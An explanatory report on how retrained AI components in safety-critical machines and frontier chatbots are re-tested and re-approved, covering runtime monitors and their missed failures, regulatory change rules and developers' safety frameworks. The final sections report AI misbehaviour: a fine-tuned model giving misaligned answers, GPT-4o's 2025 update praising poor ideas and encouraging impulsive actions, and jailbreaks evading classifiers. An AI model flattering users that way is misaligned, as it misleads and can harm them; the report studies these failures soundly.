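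The manufacturer then retrains the controller to increase output, and the new version runs the reactor closer to its limit.

| | Before the retrain | After the retrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demands on the trip per year | 0.5 | 2 |
| Trip's probability of failure on demand | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Hazardous events per year | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Mode under IEC 61508 | Low demand | High demand |

Hazardous events are now four times as frequent, although the trip itself is unchanged. The trip also now faces more than one demand a year, which takes it out of low-demand mode, so IEC 61508 grades it by dangerous failures per hour. If the trip has a single channel that engineers test once a year, its probability of failure on demand is about half its yearly rate of dangerous failures. A probability of 0.005 therefore means a rate of 0.01 a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This moves the trip from the SIL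 2 band for low demand to the SIL 1 band for high demand.

Testing the trip every three months would bring the rate of hazardous events back to about 0.0025 a year, but the trip would still be in high-demand mode. Lundteigen and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the process-plant standard, requires a SIL 2 function in that mode to tolerate one hardware fault, which it does not require in low-demand mode. The plant might therefore have to install a second sensor and valve because of a software update to a different system.

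The change is also hard to notice. A controller that causes two demands a year has a 61 percent chance of causing none in its first three months. A single plant would need three years without a demand to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one a year. Engineers can get an earlier warning by running both versions of the controller in simulation and by counting how often the pressure comes close to the trip point. If the safety case lists the demand rate as an assumption about the controller, an impact analysis of the retrain should find it.

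### What to check after each retrain

The fixed part needs the same signals as before, with the same units, ranges, timing and meaning. If the old network measured a hand's distance from the edge of the blade and the new one measures it from the centre, a limiter will accept the new numbers without reporting an error. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt or delay the simple part. A larger network could slow a monitor on the same processor. To prevent this, Sha and colleagues suggest tracking how much processor time the complex software uses or giving the safety software higher priority.

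**Detection of the new model's errors.** The reactor trip measures pressure directly, so it works with any controller that cannot raise the pressure faster than the trip can respond. A monitor that looks for suspicious patterns in a network's output depends much more on the network.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested such a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor's rule required the detector to report a nearby pedestrian with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. The detector failed this requirement in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In the two failures it missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. If a retrained detector also failed in 31 scenarios but confidently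 mislabelled the pedestrian in ten of them, the unchanged monitor might catch only 21 failures, or 68 percent.

**Joint failures.** Suppose the blade machine has a camera network that misses 1 hand in 100 and a light barrier that misses 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, 1 hand in 100,000 gets past both. Now suppose 2 percent of demands occur in dusty air, where the barrier misses 1 hand in 20, and that it misses none in clean air. If a retrained network still misses 1 hand in 100, but only in dusty air, about 1 hand in 2,000 gets past both. Joint failures are then 50 times as common, although neither part's miss rate has changed. Testing the two parts separately would not reveal this, so engineers have to test them together on the same demands.

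Redundant components are less likely to fail together if they are of different kinds. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. TR 5469 also lists separate teams, labelling rules and training data as ways to add diversity. Retraining a network and its learned backup on the same new images removes some of that diversity.

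### Why perception is harder

Sha's sorting system works because checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it, but checking whether an image contains a person is about as hard as finding the person. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks.

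Limiters are also weaker when their inputs come from the learned component. The cart's limiter calculates a safe speed from the distance to the nearest obstacle. If that distance comes from the camera network and the network misses a person, the limiter treats the aisle as empty and allows full speed.

Yang and Wang propose fixing their monitor's two misses by adding a rule that the detector must not label a pedestrian as a statue. Checking this rule requires the object's true class, which is available in simulation but not on the road, so the rule as written is useful for testing but cannot work in operation.

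Engineers can sometimes give the simple part an easier task. The light barrier in front of the blade detects that something has crossed it but not what, so it stops the blade for tools as well as hands. The camera network could still reduce needless stops by warning operators when they reach too close, but it could not cancel a stop, so it would benefit the manufacturer less. The approach is less practical on a road, where a car that stopped for every object near its path would make little progress.

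### Out-of-distribution detectors and learned monitors

If no simple check exists, engineers can try to predict when the network is likely to be wrong. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from the training data, and the machine then switches from the network to its backup.

Dario and colleagues tested this approach with three monitors on a network that locates runways in images from landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating domain. The second, an out-of-distribution detector, compared brightness and three other image properties with the training data. The third, a model-scope monitor, compared values inside the network with those it produces when its output is correct. The last column of the table below is calculated from their results on 2,212 synthetic images.

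| Monitor | Errors accepted, share of all images | Correct results rejected, share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together roughly halved the number of errors that got through, but mostly because they rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have left errors in 12.0 percent of images, not much worse than the monitors' 10.5 percent. The out-of-distribution detector was deliberately simple, and the test counted a runway as found only if the network placed it quite precisely. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

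The out-of-distribution detector did better on images that the researchers had degraded. In the heaviest fog, it cut accepted errors from 29.3 to 1.2 percent of images, but only by rejecting about 95 percent of all images. With medium frosted-glass blur, however, it caught fewer than one in six errors.

The three monitors also differ in how much they must change after a retrain. The position check can stay as it is unless the operating domain changes. The out-of-distribution detector needs new thresholds when the training data change, or it may reject the night images that engineers added. The model-scope monitor needs rebuilding after every retrain, even one on the same data, because it depends on the values inside one particular network.

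A monitor trained to predict failures can perform better than an out-of-distribution detector, which flags unusual inputs. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to recognise images in which a detector misses people. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose image model. The detector alone found 64.3 percent of the people in ordinary photographs. With the monitor's false alarm rate set to 5 percent, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Three out-of-distribution detectors raised the figure only to between 65.1 and 65.5 percent, because many of the photographs in which the detector missed someone did not look unusual.

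The trained monitor was much weaker on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people found from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. Across six unfamiliar types of image, including cartoons and sketches, it raised the average from 29.1 to 34.2 percent.

Zimmermann and colleagues kept the detector and the image model fixed. Retraining the detector would change the internal values that the monitor reads, so the manufacturer would have to retrain the monitor too and test the new pair together. TR 5469 allows monitors that use AI, but developers must consider how independent the monitor is of the main system. Independence is hard to argue for a monitor that takes its inputs from inside the network it checks.

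## Who must approve a retrained model again

A manufacturer that has retrained its network, repeated the tests and updated the safety case may still need approval before releasing the new version. Laws on medical devices, machinery, vehicles, aircraft and trains control what may go on sale, and each has a rule for when a later change needs new approval. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for changes that an engineer can describe in advance, such as a stronger motor or a corrected line of code. The rules are hard to apply to retraining because the manufacturer finds out what has changed only by testing the new network.

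### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed answer. Normally a manufacturer must make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which FDA authorises together with the device. FDA had accepted a few such plans before Congress acted, the first as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

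FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** a short list of specific changes, with the reason for each, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether software or a person will carry it out.
- **Modification protocol:** for each change, how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update. This part contains the pass marks and can state what triggers a retrain, such as a set quantity of new data.
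- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type to improve performance, accepting images from another make of scanner, and extending use to a subgroup of the original patient population once there is enough data on that subgroup. FDA will also consider plans for models that update themselves in operation, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go.

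Two of the rules guard against gradual decline. The first is that the manufacturer should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points in the share of sick patients detected. If developers compared each version only with the last, five updates could take a device from 90 to 80 percent without failing a test. If each version also had to stay within 2 points of the original, a second 2-point loss would fail. The second rule applies when a manufacturer uses the 510(k) route to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It requires the manufacturer to use the version FDA authorised for that comparison, not one later changed under a plan. A changed version can be used only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

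A plan cannot change the device's intended use and generally should not change its indications for use. It doesn't cover changes it doesn't list, or listed changes that the manufacturer makes without following the protocol. Such changes, and most revisions to the plan itself, will probably need a new submission. A device that deviates from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction.

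If a new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that change. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This exception is reasonable when, for example, a faulty disk has corrupted the test images, but it lets the manufacturer, which wants to release the update, decide why the update failed.

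The manufacturer decides whether a change fits its plan and documents the decision in its quality system. FDA may later ask for a summary of the changes, but it does not intend to re-examine whether they were adequate. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the latest version, keeps the same three parts.

Most manufacturers have not used the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7 percent. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The count covers plans, not the updates made under them, so it does not show how often manufacturers have released a retrained model this way.

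### One update under a plan

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs without an invasive procedure, is one of the few published cases. FDA authorised the program and its change plan together (DEN220040). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The plan uses older names for its first two parts: "SaMD Pre-Specifications" for the permitted changes and "Algorithm Change Protocol" for the methods.

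The updated program had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). No patient could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. Within subgroups of patients, the updated program also had to be non-inferior to the previous version, meaning that any loss of performance had to stay within a margin.

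These conditions are sensible and address the problem of averages hiding a loss in one group, but they do not limit negative flips. Suppose a subgroup has 100 patients with the disease, and the old version detects 80 of them. The new version also detects 80, but it misses 8 that the old one found and finds 8 that the old one missed. Sensitivity is unchanged, and with 95 percent confidence the true loss is below about 6.6 percentage points, so the new version would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5. With about 175 patients and the same rate of flips, it would pass at 5 points too, even though 8 percent of patients with the disease would go from a right answer to a wrong one.

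### Other countries, and models from outside suppliers

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has tried to align national practice. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) adopts the same three-part structure and asks manufacturers to keep monitoring the cumulative effect of their changes. It creates no legal duties, and some countries do not accept such plans. Countries that do accept them differ on which changes need a submission, so a plan written for one market may not work in another. IMDRF expects that including a plan will make the first submission slower and more expensive. It suggests that manufacturers worried about a late launch could instead add the plan when they first apply to change the device.

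All of this assumes that the manufacturer controls the retraining, but a device built on another company's general-purpose model may change when that company updates the model. In August 2026 FDA asked for public comment on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. According to Covington's summary, the device manufacturer must still evaluate the finished device. FDA asked what contracts or technical controls would let manufacturers detect and respond to a supplier's updates. It also raised the idea of a voluntary file in which the supplier could describe its model to FDA, and which several device makers could cite. There is little practical experience with this problem, as MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

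### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market, and to repeat it after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For many kinds of high-risk system, the provider carries out the assessment itself. If an outside body did the assessment, that body also decides whether a change requires a new one.

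For a learned component that helps keep the pressure safe in a city's gas network, the provider's original file might describe quarterly retraining on new sensor readings and the tests that each version must pass. A retrain that follows this description is a planned change and needs no new assessment. Using the component to set prices as well would change its purpose, which would require a new assessment.

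Unplanned retrains are harder to classify because the Act's recital and its definition of substantial modification set different thresholds. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's online text, would require a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance. Almost any retrain may affect accuracy or robustness, both of which the Act regulates. The definition covers only changes that do affect compliance. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a provider can fairly argue that it may test the retrained model first and then use its own results to decide whether anyone else needs to see them.

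The Act's explicit exemption for pre-determined changes fits oddly with functional safety because it covers systems that continue to learn after release, and TR 5469 and aviation rules keep such online learning out of safety functions. The exemption applies if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the first assessment. A manufacturer that retrains offline and releases numbered versions has to rely instead on the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition, which lead to the same result less directly.

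A retrain that the provider planned is not a substantial modification, even if it makes the gas component less accurate than the Act requires. In that case, the provider must correct or withdraw the system, but the failure doesn't by itself trigger a new assessment.

None of this has been tested in practice. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act before its main high-risk duties took effect. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as the gas network, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which the Act's recitals equate with a substantial modification. An unplanned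 retrain of an older system could therefore trigger all the duties at once.

### Safety components in machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, is the more immediate law for the blade machine with its camera network. Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among the products whose manufacturers must involve a notified body in assessing conformity. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has designated for this work.

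The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that learns on the factory floor clearly qualifies. A manufacturer could argue that a network that engineers retrain and then freeze falls outside the category because it does not evolve by itself. However, the Regulation's mention of machine learning suggests that the drafters intended a broader category. A careful manufacturer would ask a notified body before relying on the narrow reading.

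If the camera network is in the category, the manufacturer's choice of procedure affects whether a retrained version needs new approval. Under type examination, the notified body certifies a specific design, and the manufacturer must report any modification that may affect conformity and obtain an addition to the certificate for it. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and audits the company's quality system. A retrained version can go into new machines without separate approval, as long as the company follows the approved system. A manufacturer that retrains every quarter therefore has a reason to prefer full quality assurance.

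A different rule covers machines already in customers' factories. The Regulation also uses the term "substantial modification" here, but more narrowly than the AI Act does. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes further protection necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Suppose an integrator (a company that installs and adapts machines for customers) retrains the network and it starts missing gloved hands. The risk has increased, but the change is substantial only if it makes that kind of protection necessary. If it does, the integrator takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for what it changed.

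The Regulation also forbids a self-evolving control system from making the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, whatever the network has learned. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution of the system's behaviour. The machine must also log each version of the safety software loaded after sale and keep that record for five years after the upload, so an investigator could find out which network was running when someone was hurt.

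### Vehicles and UN Regulation 156

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs type approval before selling a vehicle model. UN Regulation 156 governs later software updates. Its definition of software includes digital data, so it covers a neural network's weights as well as code. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Within that process, the manufacturer assesses each update itself.

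The manufacturer must determine whether the update affects any type-approved system. It checks whether the descriptions in the approval file are still correct, whether the recorded test results still cover the vehicle, and whether the update adds, alters or disables functions. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must contact the approval authority, which may extend the approval, ask for further tests or require a new approval. Otherwise, the manufacturer records why the approval is unaffected and releases the update.

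Software relevant to an approval carries an identifier, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation. For automated lane-keeping systems, which UN Regulation 157 covers, it is the R157SWIN. An inspector can read it from the vehicle. The manufacturer must change it only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, so two cars with the same R157SWIN could be running different networks. To tell them apart, the authority needs the manufacturer's register, which lists the software versions covered by each identifier and includes data for checking that nobody has altered them.

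Test results are the main difficulty when a learned component is retrained. A retrained lane-keeping network does the same job, within the same speed range, on the same roads, and its description in the file may still be accurate. But the recorded tests used the old weights, so they do not cover the new ones. Under the regulation, an unchanged function is therefore not enough reason for a manufacturer to keep the old test results.

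Newer UN rules rely more on evidence that the manufacturer maintains. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles endorsed a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, physical tests, and in-service monitoring and reporting. Under this scheme, an update that invalidates part of the safety case matters even if the type-approval description stays accurate.

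The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the road safety regulator, acts mainly through recalls. In Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, the faulty software had been on the road for weeks before its replacement came out.

### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts changes to a certified aircraft design into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on characteristics that matter for airworthiness. An approved design organisation, usually the manufacturer, can classify changes and approve the minor ones itself. EASA must approve most major changes before release.

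Under EASA's guidance on classifying changes, a change to the executable code of software at Level A or B, the two strictest aviation levels, is major unless it only varies a parameter value within a range already verified for the earlier certification. This exception applies the car industry's calibration-data idea to the test for approval. Retraining in a sense only varies parameter values, but a proof over ranges of weights would rarely cover enough to justify classifying the whole change as minor.

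EASA has so far addressed only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning excludes online learning. The agency expects to rely on a joint standard from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which sets out a development process for these models. The standard was still a draft when EASA proposed its own detailed AI guidance in November 2025. Retraining a frozen model produces a distinct new version, which goes through the ordinary classification of changes.

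### Railways

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, is less favourable to learned components. Its table of architecture techniques lists machine learning but makes no recommendation for or against it, even for software without a SIL. A draft amendment from April 2026, reproduced in part in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, adds guidance but no new technical requirements. The drafters thought it too early for less restrictive provisions. The catalogue entry gives April 2027 as the expected publication date.

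According to the draft, nobody can yet be confident of solving four problems: making the training data complete and accurate enough, verifying the trained software, validating that it has learned the right function, and dealing with adversarial attacks and missing causality. On verification, the draft states that engineers cannot tell how much of a trained network a test has covered and cannot make up for this with static analysis. These problems recur each time the model is retrained.

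The amendment has looser rules for AI tools that help engineers write or test software. Under it, engineers should still record the versions of any evolving model or data set behind a cloud-based tool, and consider keeping a local copy. Otherwise, a railway company might be unable to reproduce the work behind its approved software after a supplier retrains the model.

EU law, rather than EN 50716, determines who must approve a change to a railway. Under EU Regulation 402/2013, the company proposing the change decides whether it is significant, using criteria that include the consequences of failure, novelty, complexity, and whether the company can monitor or reverse the change. A significant change needs a full risk assessment and a report from an independent assessment body. Another criterion, additionality, requires the company to take into account all recent safety-related changes to the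 same system that it judged not significant. Ten small retrains can therefore become significant at the tenth, even if each seemed harmless compared with the previous version. A modified train also needs a new vehicle authorisation if the change could adversely affect the train's overall level of safety.

### How the regimes differ

| Regime | Who first decides that a change is minor or covered | Evidence needed for a retrain | Outside approval before release |
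| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer, against its authorised plan | Tests and pass marks in the plan, on separate test data | No if the change follows the plan; otherwise usually yes |
| EU AI Act | Provider, or the outside body that certified the system | Continued compliance with the high-risk requirements | Only for a substantial modification, and only where the first assessment involved an outside body |
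| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | Updated risk assessment and technical file | Yes for changes affecting a certified type; not for each version under full quality assurance |
| UN Regulation 156 | Manufacturer, under an audited process | Recorded assessment of the effect on each approval | Yes if the update affects a type approval |
| EASA | Approved design organisation | Proof that the changed design still meets the certification rules | Yes for most major changes |
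| EU railways | Company proposing the change | Risk assessment, with an independent report if significant | Yes if the train needs a new authorisation |

In every row, someone with an interest in releasing the update usually makes the first decision. Regulators accept this because they could not review every change, and they try to control it by auditing the company's process. An auditor can often check the decision for ordinary software by reading the code, but for a retrained network the auditor has only the test results and would have to ask how the company chose the tests.

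### Whether a plan can limit what the new model does

A plan that specifies the data, the training method, the tests and the people who sign off still cannot guarantee how the resulting network will behave on an input that nobody tested. When FDA authorised Fibresolve's plan, the updated network did not exist, so the reviewers approved only the process for producing it.

Regulators approved the first version on test results, without knowing its full behaviour. Defenders of these plans can argue, largely correctly, that the evidence for a new version is just as good if it passes equally demanding tests on equally fresh data. FDA's guidance asks manufacturers to generate the same information they would otherwise have submitted. But nobody outside the company looks at the results before release, and the company can more easily try again after a failure. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 percent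 of unacceptable networks. A company that tests twenty such networks, with fresh data each time, has a 64 percent chance of at least one pass. The chance would be the same if a regulator used the test, but few companies would make twenty submissions.

The pass marks do limit behaviour, but only as precisely as the tests can measure it. For a SIL 2 function that seldom has to act, a plan could require every version to handle 3,000 new demands without failure. A company with good recordings might manage this four times a year. No company could collect the 30 million failure-free hours needed for a continuous function every quarter. Diagnostic software has a much easier target because its pass marks are for sensitivity and specificity, where an error rate of several percent can be acceptable.

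Monitoring after release helps mostly with frequent faults, and only after users have encountered them. A better reply to the objection is to limit the whole machine and let the network change. The Machinery Regulation does this when it confines a self-evolving system to its defined task and movement space. A plan for the blade machine could likewise allow any retraining of the camera network, provided that a certified light barrier can always stop the blade and the network cannot override the barrier. The notified body would then approve a limit that holds for every later version of the network.

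Without such a barrier, who must approve a new version depends largely on whether someone can catch the network's mistakes. Radiology accounts for more than half of the plans FDA authorised in 2024, probably partly because a doctor usually reads the same scan. The operator of the blade machine has no comparable check, so a network that stops the blade on its own would need either the light barrier or outside review of each new version's test results.

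## How frontier developers reassess a model after an update

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to get approval before updating one. The developer decides whether an update needs a new safety assessment, and the law mostly governs what the developer must document and who can see it.

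### What counts as an update

The weights are only part of the system a user interacts with. The developer also writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), connects the model to tools such as web search, and adds safeguards such as classifiers, which are smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers.

| Change | Do the model's weights change? | Does it usually get a new name? |
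| --- | --- | --- |
| New pretraining on a large body of data | Yes | Yes, a new name or number |
| Further fine-tuning | Yes | A new dated version for software developers, but often no new name in a chat app |
| New system prompt | No | No |
| New tools | Only if the developer also trains the model to use them | No, though the developer usually announces the feature |
| Altered safeguards | No | No |

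Only the first two rows involve retraining, but the changes in the other rows can affect behaviour just as visibly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt.

Safeguards change often by design. In its plans for protecting more capable models, Anthropic (2026) describes classifiers that it updates regularly, and retrains rapidly when someone finds a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the restrictions). A request that succeeds one day may therefore fail the next, even though the main model is the same.

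### Triggers in the developers' own frameworks

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an analysis if it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also does so within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either from serious misalignment or from automating research.

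A public update that makes a model less honest but no more capable doesn't meet the first condition. Anthropic may not cover it until the next Risk Report, which could take almost seven months because a report can describe the models as they stood 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, describing its abilities and test results, but this would cover the update only if it counts as a new model.

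Anthropic's older rule was easier to check than its current one. From October 2024, it required Anthropic to repeat its comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. The current rule uses the phrase "significantly more capable", which leaves Anthropic to judge when several small updates add up to a large one.

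Anthropic may use evidence from earlier models in two ways. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, and it may argue from its experience with earlier models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and one of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier models suggests this. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which bears directly on that claim.

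The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that competitors' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too.

Outside review is compulsory if the trust requests it, or if a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 10 November that it had met this threshold based on what it expects from future models, but the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, says that model does not meet it. Read literally, the November determination does not make any existing model "highly capable", so it would not trigger the review by itself.

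Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by an existing safeguards report. This can include small updates with unexpectedly large capability gains and deployment changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model. Otherwise, existing reports carry over while they still reasonably apply. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. To keep up with more frequent model releases, the framework calls for automated evaluations, with deeper checks from time to time.

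OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its approach is still based on this framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the same day, applies parts of it to legal duties in California and the EU. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise a model's report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk.

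OpenAI has also moved some checks to an earlier stage. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI also paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for future Astra versions for longer, and restarted one on 28 August 2026 under new safety and security requirements.

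Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) also centres on capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind commits to detecting these levels throughout a model's lifecycle. Version 3.0 (September 2025) called for a risk assessment before a model's first external deployment, and another for any later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. Internal governance bodies make the decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, calls the new governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

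All three frameworks are designed mainly to detect dangerous new abilities, so their triggers for reassessment are less likely to pick up a retrain that makes a model's behavior worse while its abilities stay the same or improve.

### Legal triggers in the EU and California

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers conduct more explicitly. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and must update it if something materially undermines that explanation. The Code's examples include:

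- further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use that materially change the model's capabilities or propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways);
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss, including one with a similar model;
- better evaluation methods, or other evidence that the first assessment was wrong.

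If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will come out within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

A developer can reuse earlier evidence for a model in that last category. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the developer compares the new model with a reference model that has been through the full process and whose risks were acceptable. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards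 that could be expected to increase the risk. If it qualifies, the developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise expects.

The benchmarks in this comparison measure dangerous capability, so a lower score counts as safer. A retrained model could match the old one on all of them and still behave worse in ways they don't measure. The condition on differences is meant to address this, but it covers only differences the developer knows about.

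In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. A fine-tuned update from the same provider is therefore legally the same model, even if it has a new name.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. The company's duties as a provider are limited to the modification.

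Hardly any product company will reach that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is more than half a million times higher. The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is also a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. A company that fine-tunes a model below the threshold may still have duties under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

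California's SB 53 has a simpler trigger. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

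The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a report. An analysis by the California State Assembly confirms that only large developers must publish a framework, so smaller developers have the same reporting trigger but need not publish how they determine whether a modification meets it. Anthropic has proposed a similar federal rule requiring developers to update system cards when they substantially modify a model.

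### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The model's name did not change, and OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

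On 2 May, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explained what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

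Before release, the update went through OpenAI's usual checks. The automated evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. That test offered little protection because, like the new training signal, it largely measured whether users approved.

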